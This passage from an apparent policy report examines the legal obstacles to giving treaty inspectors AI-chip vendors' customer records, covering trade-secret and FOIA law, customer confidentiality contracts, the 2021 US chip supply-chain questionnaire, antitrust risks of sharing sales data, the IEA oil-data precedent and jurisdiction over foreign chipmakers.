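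The drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One question in their petition is whether companies in highly regulated industries lack any reasonable expectations about their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). The AI developer xAI filed a brief at the petition stage, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

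xAI has a takings claim of its own, against a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to block that law in March 2026 because, as Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, reports, the company had not shown that it would expose any trade secrets. Nvidia would find that easier to show for a list of names, quantities and prices.

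Still, each of these laws involved publication or use for a competitor's benefit. Under *Monsanto*, an owner loses a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. If inspectors have that duty and fulfill it, the list remains secret and the vendor will struggle to prove a loss. A vendor whose list leaked from the inspectors' office would have a much better case, though it might have trouble holding the US government responsible for a leak by people the government doesn't employ.

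### Passing the records to inspectors

When Congress wrote the main American laws on business records held by the government, it had the public, competitors and other federal agencies in mind. None of the four laws in the table mentions chip inspectors.

| Law | Could officials send customer records to inspectors today? | What new legislation would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Only if some other law authorises it | Clear authority to send specified records |
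| Export-control confidentiality clause, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Probably, if the Secretary of Commerce finds it in the national interest | Inspectors as named recipients, and a duty to send the records |
| Protection of export filings, 13 U.S.C. 301(g) | Probably, after a similar finding | The same, plus reports on shipments that need no filing |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | It neither authorises nor forbids this | Express protection for records that come back from inspectors |

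The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information without legal authority, including information about a company's operations or sources of income. This covers customer lists, since customers are a source of income. But the 1981 U.S. Department of Justice opinion concluded that a general authorisation is enough to permit disclosure, and that it can come from a statute, a subpoena or a properly grounded regulation.

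A treaty might also count as legal authority, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. An official who could go to prison for a mistake would reasonably want that law in place first.

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for export controls requires the Commerce Department to withhold from the public licence applications, required reports, evidence from investigations, and information that the government obtains or furnishes in connection with a treaty, unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The section's provisions for sharing this information cover congressional committees, the Government Accountability Office and federal agencies, but do not mention foreign governments or international bodies.

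The 1981 opinion, which dealt with an earlier version of this clause, concluded that Congress had restricted only disclosure to the public. It also reasoned that a Secretary who could release information to everyone could release it to a few agencies, and could approve this for a whole class of records at once. The President could order the Secretary to do so. By the same logic, the Secretary could approve regular, confidential transfers to inspectors.

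Nvidia's lawyers would have two good replies. First, Congress listed the intended recipients and did not include inspectors. Second, the opinion concerned federal agencies, whose staff generally face the same penalties for leaks as the officials who collected the records, and foreign inspectors would not face those penalties.

It is less clear how Nvidia could get a court to hear these arguments. Companies that want to stop a federal agency from releasing their data usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that Act's provisions on court review, so Nvidia might have only constitutional claims, such as a claim that the government took its property without just compensation.

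Under BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the bureau's under secretary can also approve the release of licence information. Transfers approved this way would start more quickly, but a later under secretary could end them just as quickly. Inspectors could rely on receiving the records only if Congress required the transfers.

Export filings list the exporter, foreign recipient, goods, quantity, value and destination, which make up most of a customer record. They are exempt from public disclosure unless the Secretary finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The Code of Federal Regulations then allows the Secretary to release them with safeguards that limit who sees them, which suits inspectors well.

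The filings do not cover every shipment, however. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no US filing because it is not exported from the United States, and most US shipments to Canada do not need one either. According to the same regulation, ocean cargo manifests can be public, though shippers may ask the government to withhold their names and addresses. A vendor that ships by sea without making this request has weakened its claim to secrecy.

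The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose from a newspaper's request for each store's income from food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

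A chip vendor's customer list would easily qualify for Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act if BIS had promised to protect it. Since a 2016 amendment, an agency withholding records must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, but that should not be difficult for recent names and prices. Export records are also protected by Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold. In *Lessner v. Department of Commerce* (1987), the department had refused to name the holders of export licences, partly because the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

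These exemptions would help inspectors indirectly, since vendors would have less reason to fear that a rival could get the list by filing a request. They would also matter if inspectors sent the U.S. government a foreign server maker's sales records, because that company would want assurance that American journalists and competitors could not obtain them. Exemption 4 probably covers such records already, but a specific clause would remove the doubt.

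Congress would also have to deal with records of domestic sales, which BIS could collect through a Defense Production Act survey. The Act's confidentiality rule lets officials disclose this information only if the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. A treaty that promised equal inspection of all members would need a more dependable way to share these records with inspectors.

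Congress could copy existing laws. Under the arms-export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information*, licence information is generally confidential, but Congress makes the countries, types and quantities of licensed weapons public by default. Those are close to the facts that inspectors need for a national count of chips. A newer part of the U.S. Code, on American investment in foreign technology, could be a model for sharing customer names. It lets officials share company information with the governments of allies and partners when national security requires it, subject to confidentiality. China would not qualify, and an international inspectorate might not either. The law that carries out the chemical-weapons treaty does make an exception to confidentiality for an international body.

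None of these models would establish how to punish an inspector who sells the list to a share trader. The Trade Secrets Act applies to American officials and a few people who work with them, and international staff often have immunity from national courts. Congress could allow each transfer only if the inspectorate has its own penalties for leaks and its member states agree to lift the immunity of anyone who leaks.

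## Do confidentiality clauses with customers prevent disclosure?

Vendors usually promise their customers to keep orders and prices secret, and a vendor that breaks the promise may lose the customer or be sued. But their contracts normally include a compelled-disclosure exception, which lets a company reveal confidential information when the law requires it. A confidentiality clause is therefore a serious obstacle to inspectors only when the vendor has no legal duty to answer them.

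### What the contracts provide

Outsiders cannot read most chip supply contracts. Nvidia sells on standard terms that it supplies when it acknowledges an order, unless the customer has an individual agreement. A separate signed agreement also overrides Broadcom's (2025) published terms of sale. The largest buyers presumably have such agreements. A few are public because US securities rules require companies to file important contracts, though companies are allowed to redact sensitive passages.

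Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, signed a *Master Services Agreement* (2023) with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that was by far its largest customer at the time. The agreement treats as confidential any information the parties exchange about their business, customers or suppliers, as well as its own terms. Under a clause like this, a vendor needs the customer's written consent to tell an outsider what the customer ordered or paid.

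Under the exception, Cerebras may give confidential information to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or anyone else if the law requires it. Cerebras must first warn G42 in writing, if that is practical and lawful, and consult G42 about when, how and how much to disclose. It must also try to get a written promise of confidentiality from the recipient.

AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement* dates from 2009, when AMD turned its factories into a separate foundry, GlobalFoundries, and became its customer. Its confidentiality exception covers information that a party has to disclose under "a governmental order or decree or other legal requirement". That party must give prompt notice beforehand and, if asked, help keep the information confidential, for example by obtaining a court order that limits who can see it. GlobalFoundries' contract with Soitec, its French materials supplier, has a shorter exception,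 "Except as required by law", and also requires written notice before any disclosure.

The duty to warn would cause little trouble with routine reports, because a vendor could tell all its customers once that it sends sales figures to inspectors every quarter. But if inspectors were investigating a buyer they suspected of keeping chips at an undeclared site, a warning from the vendor would give the buyer time to move them. The Cerebras contract allows for laws that forbid a warning, but the notice provisions in the other two contracts do not. A law on inspections should therefore state when a vendor must keep a request secret.

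If a vendor breaks the clause, the customer can claim damages, but these may be small. The AMD contract rules out claims for lost profits and indirect losses, which would probably be most of the harm if a competitor saw AMD's orders. Cerebras and G42 agreed that damages alone would not be an adequate remedy, so either can ask a court for an injunction to stop a disclosure. G42 can also terminate the contract immediately for a material breach. Cerebras earned most of its 2023 revenue from G42, so it had more to fear from termination than from damages.

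These duties last a long time. Cerebras and G42 set no end date. AMD and GlobalFoundries must protect information for five years after its disclosure or two years after the contract ends, whichever is later. Their contract was still in force in December 2021, according to AMD's *First Amendment to Amended and Restated Wafer Supply Agreement Amendment No. 7* (2022), so orders from 2009 were still confidential then. Similar duties would cover many of the old sales records that inspectors would want.

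Securities filings show how a regulator can obtain information withheld from competitors. Cerebras (2023) filed a G42 purchase order for its CS-2 computers but blacked out the quantities, which inspectors would need. In the services agreement it also filed, Cerebras agrees to give the Securities and Exchange Commission the omitted information on request.

### Four requests compared

The table applies the two customer contracts to four requests that a vendor might receive.

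| Request | AMD and GlobalFoundries | Cerebras and G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic subpoena | Excuses the vendor | Excuses the vendor |
| Voluntary government questionnaire | No excuse | No excuse |
| Foreign government's order | Excuses the vendor if the order binds it | Probably excuses the vendor |
| Treaty body's request, with no domestic law behind it | No excuse | Probably no excuse |

A subpoena would protect the vendor even if the contract had no exception for legally required disclosure, because American courts do not let companies contract out of their duty to produce evidence. A vendor that is willing to help investigators but worries about its customer may ask for a "friendly" subpoena. When BIS starts with an informal request, a vendor with a strict contract has a reason to wait for a subpoena.

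A voluntary questionnaire offers no such protection, since the vendor is free to decline, even if officials threaten to compel an answer later. The vendor can ask its customers for permission to answer, or send totals that do not reveal any one customer's orders.

The effect of a foreign government's order depends more on the contract's wording. The Cerebras contract is unusually broad, since it counts orders from regulatory bodies "anywhere in the world" as applicable law and mentions the UAE by name. The AMD contract does not specify which governments it means, so GlobalFoundries would have to show that the order was binding on it. That is a matter of jurisdiction, and would be easier to show if GlobalFoundries had a factory in that government's country.

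A treaty normally binds states, not companies. If an international inspectorate wrote directly to a vendor, and no domestic law required an answer, its letter would count as a voluntary request under most contracts. Cerebras's lawyers could try to argue that the inspectorate is a regulatory body under the company's contract with G42, which defines one as a body with authority to regulate, investigate or influence the company's business, "whether under a statutory scheme or otherwise". G42 would reply that the inspectorate had no authority over Cerebras and had not mandated disclosure. Cerebras would be unwise to risk losing G42, its largest customer, over that argument.

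Member states could solve the problem by passing laws that require vendors to answer inspectors or to report to a national authority, the government office that collects data for a treaty body. The exceptions in existing contracts for disclosures required by law would then apply without renegotiation. Vendors could also name inspectors as permitted recipients in new contracts, but that would not cover past sales.

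### The 2021 supply-chain request

In 2021 the US government asked chipmakers for their customers' names without first requiring them to answer. A global chip shortage had stopped production at American car plants. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spent months trying to find out how companies were allocating their supply, but many had refused to hand over business data, according to *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021). Suppliers accused some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed, and customers complained that they could not get straight answers about deliveries.

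Raimondo met companies on 23 September and gave them 45 days to fill in a questionnaire. It was voluntary, but she said, "If they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice," and warned that she might use the Defense Production Act to make it compulsory.

BIS's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) appeared the next day, with a deadline of 8 November. It had 13 questions for companies that make or distribute chips and 13 for companies that buy them. BIS asked the makers:

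- which types of chip they could produce, and their annual sales from 2019 to 2021 by expected end use
- for the products with the largest backlog, sales in the past month and where they were made and packaged
- each of those products' top three customers, with the estimated share of its sales that went to each
- delivery times in 2019 and now, and typical and current inventories
- how they divided up supply when demand exceeded capacity, and whether they planned to expand

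Buyers had to describe their purchases, stocks and unfilled needs, and say how much they bought through distributors.

The question about customers caused the most trouble. BIS could have estimated how many chips each customer bought, although it did not ask for that number. If a company had sold 10,000 units of a product in the past month and its largest customer usually took 40%, that customer had probably received about 4,000. BIS promised not to publish confidential answers if companies marked them and also supplied a public version. This promise did not solve the contractual problem, because a confidentiality clause also restricts what a vendor may tell the government in private.

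TSMC assured its clients on 30 September that it would not reveal their information, Taiwan News reported. Its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company would "definitely not leak" sensitive information, especially about customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, promised help if Taiwanese companies faced unreasonable demands. Some of TSMC's local investors asked a court in Hsinchu for a provisional injunction to establish that the company could refuse, Verdict reported.

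Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister who also sat on TSMC's board, thought the company could answer the questions without disclosing its clients' confidential information, which is roughly what it did.

South Korea's finance ministry called the companies' planned response a "voluntary submission" and said they were negotiating with the United States over how much data to provide, according to The Japan Times. Some in the industry thought companies might treat the request as obligatory because of the threat behind it. For a confidentiality clause, though, the important point was that the ministry called the submission voluntary.

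Bloomberg reported that by the deadline Raimondo had telephoned the chief executives of all the major chip producers, and that every one had promised to comply. On deadline day, she repeated her threat to use the Act. TSMC's answers contained no customer-specific information. Samsung also left out its customers, citing "contractual obligations" and saying it had consulted the Commerce Department. SK Hynix, the other large Korean chipmaker, said the information it provided was consistent with keeping its clients' trust.

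If Samsung's contracts resembled AMD's, its legal excuse was valid, because nothing yet required it to answer. A compulsory survey would have removed that excuse if the order bound Samsung. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for complying with orders under the Act. No public record shows that Commerce later used the Act to get the missing names.

### What Commerce learned without the names

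The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. Commerce rated both the quantity and quality of the responses as high. It said it was following up with companies that had not replied or had provided less information than their peers.

Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The main bottleneck was factory capacity to process wafers, and the worst shortages were in a few older types of chip used in products such as cars and medical devices. Commerce could therefore diagnose the shortage without a list of TSMC's or Samsung's customers, just as inspectors could check a national total without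 buyers' names.

But Raimondo also wanted to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, and the published results show much less about that. The fall in median stocks suggests that most buyers who replied were not hoarding the scarcest chips. However, a median can't reveal a few companies with very large stockpiles, and those companies had good reason not to reply. Inspectors trying to find an undeclared data centre would have the same difficulty, because they would be looking for one unusual buyer.

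Commerce could also fill some of the gaps in the sellers' answers by asking buyers about their own purchases. This would be less useful to inspectors under a chip agreement, because the buyers might be the ones hiding something.

### Why a foundry protects its customers

TSMC would have had a reason to withhold the names even if its contracts had allowed it to disclose them. It makes chips for competing companies, including Nvidia and AMD, and each has to give it a lot of information. AMD's contract with GlobalFoundries, for example, required AMD to send a monthly forecast of its needs by product and manufacturing process. A competitor who saw those forecasts would learn which products AMD expected to sell well and when it planned to move to a newer process.

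GlobalFoundries also had to keep its other customers' information confidential from AMD. AMD could send an independent auditor to check that the foundry had calculated certain prices correctly. But GlobalFoundries did not have to show AMD its agreements with anyone else, even though both companies expected AMD to be the foundry's main customer in the early years.

Fang called customer trust one of the keys to TSMC's success, and the company promised secrecy while it was still studying the questionnaire. SK Hynix also cited trust to explain its answer, while Samsung cited its contracts. The difference matters because a government can remove the contractual obstacle with a subpoena or a survey, but customers may still resent a vendor that seems too willing to help.

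Some customers may fear the US government more than they fear their competitors. The Japan Times reported concerns in China that the United States could use information from TSMC and others to impose sanctions on Chinese companies. A promise to keep customer names from rivals would not have reassured those customers.

A reporting duty that applies to every vendor would remove much of the commercial penalty for disclosure. Suppose TSMC had named its customers in 2021 and Samsung had not. A customer that valued secrecy would have had a reason to give its next order to Samsung. If both companies had been required to report, the customer would have gained nothing by switching, and TSMC could truthfully have said that it had no choice. The mandatory foundry reports that BIS introduced in 2025 follow this principle, although they leave out the largest designers.

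This answer is strongest for foundries making the most advanced chips, because TSMC dominates that market and its customers have few alternatives. It is weaker for server makers and distributors, which are more numerous. If some of them were based in states outside the agreement, buyers who wanted to avoid inspectors could order from them, and vendors that reported would lose business. An equal duty also would not reassure a customer who expects the names to lead to sanctions, since that risk would be the same whichever vendor reported the sale. That customer would want to know what inspectors and their governments were allowed to do with the records.

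## Would sharing sales data expose chipmakers to antitrust claims?

A reporting duty that covers every vendor would collect close competitors' sales figures in one place. A vendor that can see only its own figures faces little antitrust risk. But if Nvidia and AMD could see what the other had sold last month, and to whom, both could face lawsuits in the United States and Europe, even if they never discussed prices.

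### How an exchange of data can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Price-fixing is the best-known violation, but an agreement to swap information can by itself violate the law.

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court found that 18 makers of cardboard boxes had violated antitrust law by sharing prices with each other. The companies shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the southeastern United States. A company would ask a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same favour later. The companies did this only occasionally, never agreed to stick to a price, and could often have got the figures from customers. The Court still ruled against them because a company that learned a rival's price usually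 matched it, which kept prices within a narrow range.

The boxes were practically identical, and customers bought only as many as they needed. When every seller matched a price cut, they sold no more boxes in total and earned less on the same sales. A seller who expected rivals to match a cut therefore had little reason to make one.

The Court distinguished two older cases. In one, makers of maple flooring had circulated average costs without identifying the parties to any sale. In the other, cement makers had exchanged the prices they charged named customers, but to catch contractors who fraudulently ordered more cement than a job needed. Chip vendors might use the cement case to defend sharing information about a buyer who seems to be splitting orders to stay under a limit. They would face less legal risk if they left out prices, which they don't need for that purpose.

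Justice Fortas, who joined the majority, did not think such exchanges were automatically illegal. He relied on evidence of an actual effect on prices, including sharp price cuts at times when some companies had stopped exchanging. The three dissenters found the evidence too weak and noted that anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could start making boxes, and that the number of makers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Chipmakers could not argue that entry is easy, since a new competitor to Nvidia or TSMC would need billions of dollars. The trial court's later judgment in *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970) barred the box makers from exchanging information on specific sales to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilise prices.

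Using an intermediary does not remove the risk. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), 14 companies with 80 to 90% of the oil and petrochemical industry shared salary data through a consultant, Towers Perrin, which compiled it and sent it back, according to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*. Todd, an employee, claimed this held down pay. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, but it let the case go ahead on the information exchange alone. Courts judge such claims under the "rule of reason", weighing an exchange's harm to competition against its benefits.

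European law can be stricter. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors), an exchange of information can be illegal "by object", without proof that it affected the market. The information need only be commercially sensitive and capable of removing uncertainty about how a competitor will behave. Examples include pricing intentions and current production capacity. Both the company that discloses the information and the one that accepts it can break the rule, even if the data pass through a third party.

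### Which chip data are most sensitive

The antitrust risk is greatest when there are few sellers and the data are recent, private and tied to named customers. Inspectors' requests could involve all of these conditions. A competitor can learn a lot about a named cloud company's next order from last month's order, but very little from a five-year-old order for a discontinued chip. The European guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because this depends on how quickly prices and contracts change.

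AI chips are harder to substitute for one another than cardboard boxes, which helps vendors answer an antitrust claim. A customer whose software runs on Nvidia's chips can't easily switch to AMD's, so Nvidia doesn't have to match every AMD discount. The market for high-bandwidth memory is more like the box market, because its few main makers sell broadly similar products. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix (then called Hynix), pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing the prices of an earlier generation of memory chips. Collecting sales data from memory makers would therefore need particular care.

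### Three ways to report

| Design | Do rivals agree to share data? | What could rivals learn? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor reports alone to a government | No | Nothing, unless officials pass it on | Low |
| Vendors build a shared registry | Yes | Anything the registry lets them look up | High if rivals can see entries, moderate if an independent operator keeps them apart |
| An inspectorate publishes data or returns them to vendors | Not if the law requires the reports | Whatever they can work out from the totals | Low to moderate for vendors, but competition may still suffer |

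A vendor that reports on its own has made no agreement with its competitors. BIS's foundry reports work this way, as did the Commerce Department's 2021 questionnaire. In Europe, Article 101 does not apply to a company's conduct if the law leaves it no choice. Vendors may lobby together about what the reporting form should cover, since American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government, but they should not compare their answers.

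A registry that vendors set up themselves is an agreement between competitors, so its legality depends on who can see which data. If a distributor could look up every order a buyer had placed with other distributors, it could more easily spot a buyer who was spreading purchases around, but it would also learn which customers its rivals had won. A registry that showed only whether a buyer was within the limit would reveal much less. Access would be awkward to manage because some customers are also competitors. Google, for example, buys Nvidia's chips and designs its own.

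If an inspectorate publishes totals from compulsory reports, a court is unlikely to hold vendors liable for obeying the law. The risk rises if vendors report voluntarily or help choose what to publish, because the arrangement would then look more like the one in *Todd*. Buyers could be worse off in either case, and they might have nobody to sue if the law required the reports.

### Three vendors and one buyer

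Suppose vendors A, B and C sell similar chips in a country where one cloud company is the only buyer. It buys 100,000 chips a quarter at $30,000 each. A supplies 50,000, B 30,000 and C 20,000. Each chip costs $15,000 to make, so B makes a gross profit of $450 million a quarter.

B secretly offers the buyer chips at $27,000 each, and the buyer moves orders for 20,000 chips from A to B. B now sells 50,000 chips a quarter at a profit of $12,000 each, or $600 million. A knows that it has lost 20,000 sales but not whether the buyer went to a rival or needed fewer chips. The buyer may tell A that a rival undercut it, but the buyer has a reason to say so even if it isn't true.

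If inspectors publish the national total at the end of the quarter, A can subtract its own 30,000 sales from the total, which is still 100,000, and see that its rivals' sales have risen from 50,000 to 70,000. A then matches the lower price and wins back its 20,000 orders. B is left with 30,000 sales at $12,000 profit each, or $360 million a quarter.

| What happens | B's profit over a year |
|---|---|
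| B offers no discount | $1.80 billion |
| B offers a discount and A never finds out | $2.40 billion |
| B offers a discount and A matches it after one quarter | $1.68 billion |

If B expects A to see the total, B does better by not offering the discount, and the buyer keeps paying $30,000. The effect is the same as in the box case, even though the inspectors have published no prices or customer names.

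Totals for each chip model would reveal even more, because only one vendor sells each model. Inspectors need reports by model but don't need to publish them that way. If they published only once a year, B could profit from its discount for several quarters before A noticed.

### The current US guidance

In 1993, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing US antitrust law, set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs that they would not normally challenge. Their policy statements were written for health care, but other industries used them too. A third party had to run the survey using data more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could account for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any company's data. The Justice Department withdrew the statements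 in February 2023, and the FTC did the same that July.

Chip sales would rarely have qualified. The example has only three vendors, and vendor A supplies half the total. In the real market, Nvidia alone would exceed the 25% limit in most national totals. The withdrawal therefore affected chipmakers less than companies in less concentrated industries.

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and asked whether companies needed guidance on sharing information and data. Comments closed on 24 April. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

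The Justice Department is still interested in information exchanges. Customers have accused turkey producers of swapping confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats and using the data to cut supply and raise prices. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement in that case in March 2026 without taking a position on the merits. The department has also settled its own case against Agri Stats, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. An inspectorate that sent vendors detailed benchmarks would provide a similar service.

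Antitrust agencies have been more relaxed about companies sharing information for security purposes. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they have suggested that properly structured exchanges of technical data on cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Vendors could make a similar case for warning each other about suspected smugglers, although a customer's name is more commercially sensitive than a description of malicious software.

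Vendors planning a registry could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI developers who agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but favoured guidance, and several mentioned business review letters. One panellist warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition, citing the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978).

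A business review letter doesn't stop private parties from suing for three times their losses. A private suit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Only Congress could give chip vendors firm protection against antitrust suits, and the executive branch is suspicious of exemptions for AI companies. When AI developers sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Chip vendors would be asking for a much narrower exemption, since they would only be reporting their sales, not limiting them.

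### The oil companies' data system

Governments faced a similar problem with oil. After Arab producers cut supplies in 1973, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) under the 1974 *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. Members promised to share oil if the group's supplies fell by 7% or more. This required figures that only the oil companies had. The agreement's chapter on its information system is still in place after amendments in 2022.

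Under the system's General Section, each government collects data from oil companies operating on its territory, including their production, stocks, costs and prices, and passes them to the IEA. Governments must do this without prejudicing competition, and the agreement excludes individual sales and customer lists. Under the Special Section, governments supply whatever the IEA needs to run its emergency measures. Under limits like those in the General Section, chip inspectors could check a national total but could not find out who had bought 30,000 missing chips.

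By 1981, 47 oil companies, 21 of them American, were voluntarily supplying data to the IEA and would help move oil in an emergency, according to GAO (1981), the US Congress's audit office. GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* describes a test of this system in Paris in autumn 1976, which lasted about six weeks and involved an industry advisory group. Competitors meeting to decide who would supply which country could look much like a cartel. Chip vendors would need less antitrust protection, because inspectors only want to know where the chips went and would not ask vendors to divide up customers.

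### The antitrust defence for oil companies

Congress wrote a defence for the oil companies in 1975. Under the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* section, 42 U.S.C. 6272, they can use it against civil or criminal antitrust charges, under federal or similar state law, on these conditions:

- The company was developing a voluntary agreement or plan under the section, or carrying out one that the Attorney General had approved after consulting the FTC.
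- If it was carrying out a plan, its actions were specified in the plan or within its "reasonable contemplation".
- It followed the rules on meetings and records.
- It did not act for the purpose of injuring competition.

The company has to prove every condition except the last, which its opponent has to disprove by showing that the company meant to injure competition. The defence therefore doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and a company that strays from the plan can lose the defence.

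A regular full-time federal employee must be present at every meeting to develop or carry out an agreement. Participants must keep a full record of each meeting, with a verbatim transcript where practicable, and the Attorney General and the FTC can read it. They must also keep a record of communications outside meetings. The Attorney General can revoke approval at any time, which ends the protection for anything companies do afterwards.

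The section protects work on the IEA's information system even when there is no shortage, but it protects allocating oil only in an emergency. Its defence against breach-of-contract claims also covers only breaches caused mainly by action during an emergency. An oil company that named a customer in a routine report could not use that defence if the customer sued over a confidentiality clause. Chip inspectors would want routine reports, so a chip law would need a broader contract defence.

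A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, governs how company data leave the country. The Energy Department gives the data to the State Department, which may send them to the IEA. Officials must first combine confidential commercial data so that, as far as possible, nobody can identify the company. They may skip this step for data on allocating oil in an emergency, and for most commercial data if the President certifies that the IEA's security measures will keep the agency from revealing identifiable data to any person or country.

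The President must suspend that second exception if other members are not sending their own data. A company that fears competitive damage can petition the President for changes to the procedure. The President can also stop a transfer that would harm competition, violate antitrust law or conflict with national security.

The same section lets officials send the data without regard to the Trade Secrets Act or the export-control confidentiality clause then in force. Congress thus removed for oil two of the obstacles that officials would face in sending chip records to inspectors. But the IEA's members were all oil consumers that wanted the system to work, and most were American allies. Congress might be less willing to let officials send identifiable data to an inspectorate whose members included China.

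### The Defense Production Act alternative

Chipmakers might not need a new law if they could use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4558. The FTC describes it as a limited antitrust exemption for voluntary agreements that address production and distribution problems affecting national defence. Any industry can use it, and the September 2025 expiry date for the Act's survey power did not apply to it. The government used section 708 in 2020 to respond to COVID-19, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains.

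| | Oil programme | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carrying out the IEA agreement | National defence and preparedness |
| Finding needed at the start | None for each agreement | A possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness |
| Attorney General's role | Approves each agreement | Must find that no less anticompetitive way would work |
| Duration | Until revoked | Five years, renewable |
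| Sending data to an international body | Separate section sets the rules | No equivalent |

The President could probably make the required finding for AI chips, since export controls on them rest on security grounds. The harder problem is that section 708 protects companies working together under an American defence programme, but does not authorise officials to pass vendors' data to a treaty body.

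The Defense Production Act's antitrust protection covers only voluntary agreements. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* section provides that nothing else in the Act creates antitrust immunity. If the Commerce Department ordered a compulsory survey and two vendors coordinated their answers, the order would not protect them from antitrust claims.

Neither defence would bind a court in another country. The oil companies needed a separate exemption under European competition law, which the IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994) lists alongside the American defence. Vendors that shared chip data might need similar protection in Europe, Taiwan and South Korea. American officials also had trouble supervising the oil companies abroad. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) reports that foreign obstruction was still making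 it hard for them to get the information they needed to review deals with the companies' foreign affiliates for antitrust problems.

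## Which state can give orders to a foreign chipmaker?

American officials met foreign obstruction when they reviewed the oil companies' deals, and the problem is an old one. A government can pass a law about what companies do abroad, but it can't send officials into another country to collect documents unless that country agrees. Chip inspectors would often face this problem, because a single sale can involve companies in five countries.

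### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers usually start with the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. The year before, the French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted one of its officers, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution.

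The Court disagreed. According to the judgment on WorldCourts, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But on its own territory, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and courts to events abroad. Turkey could try Demons because he was in Turkey. Later treaties changed the rule for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think a state needs some real connection to the conduct it regulates, but the ban on enforcement abroad still stands.

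Under *Lotus*, Congress could require every foundry in the world to report its sales of AI chips, but an American official could not walk into TSMC's offices in Hsinchu and copy the ledger. The Megaspeed investigation shows the same limit. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes BIS's June 2025 end-use check at the company as voluntary. On the same day, Singapore's police impounded the chief executive's passport under Singapore's criminal procedure code, which BIS had no power to do there.

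### The links a state can use

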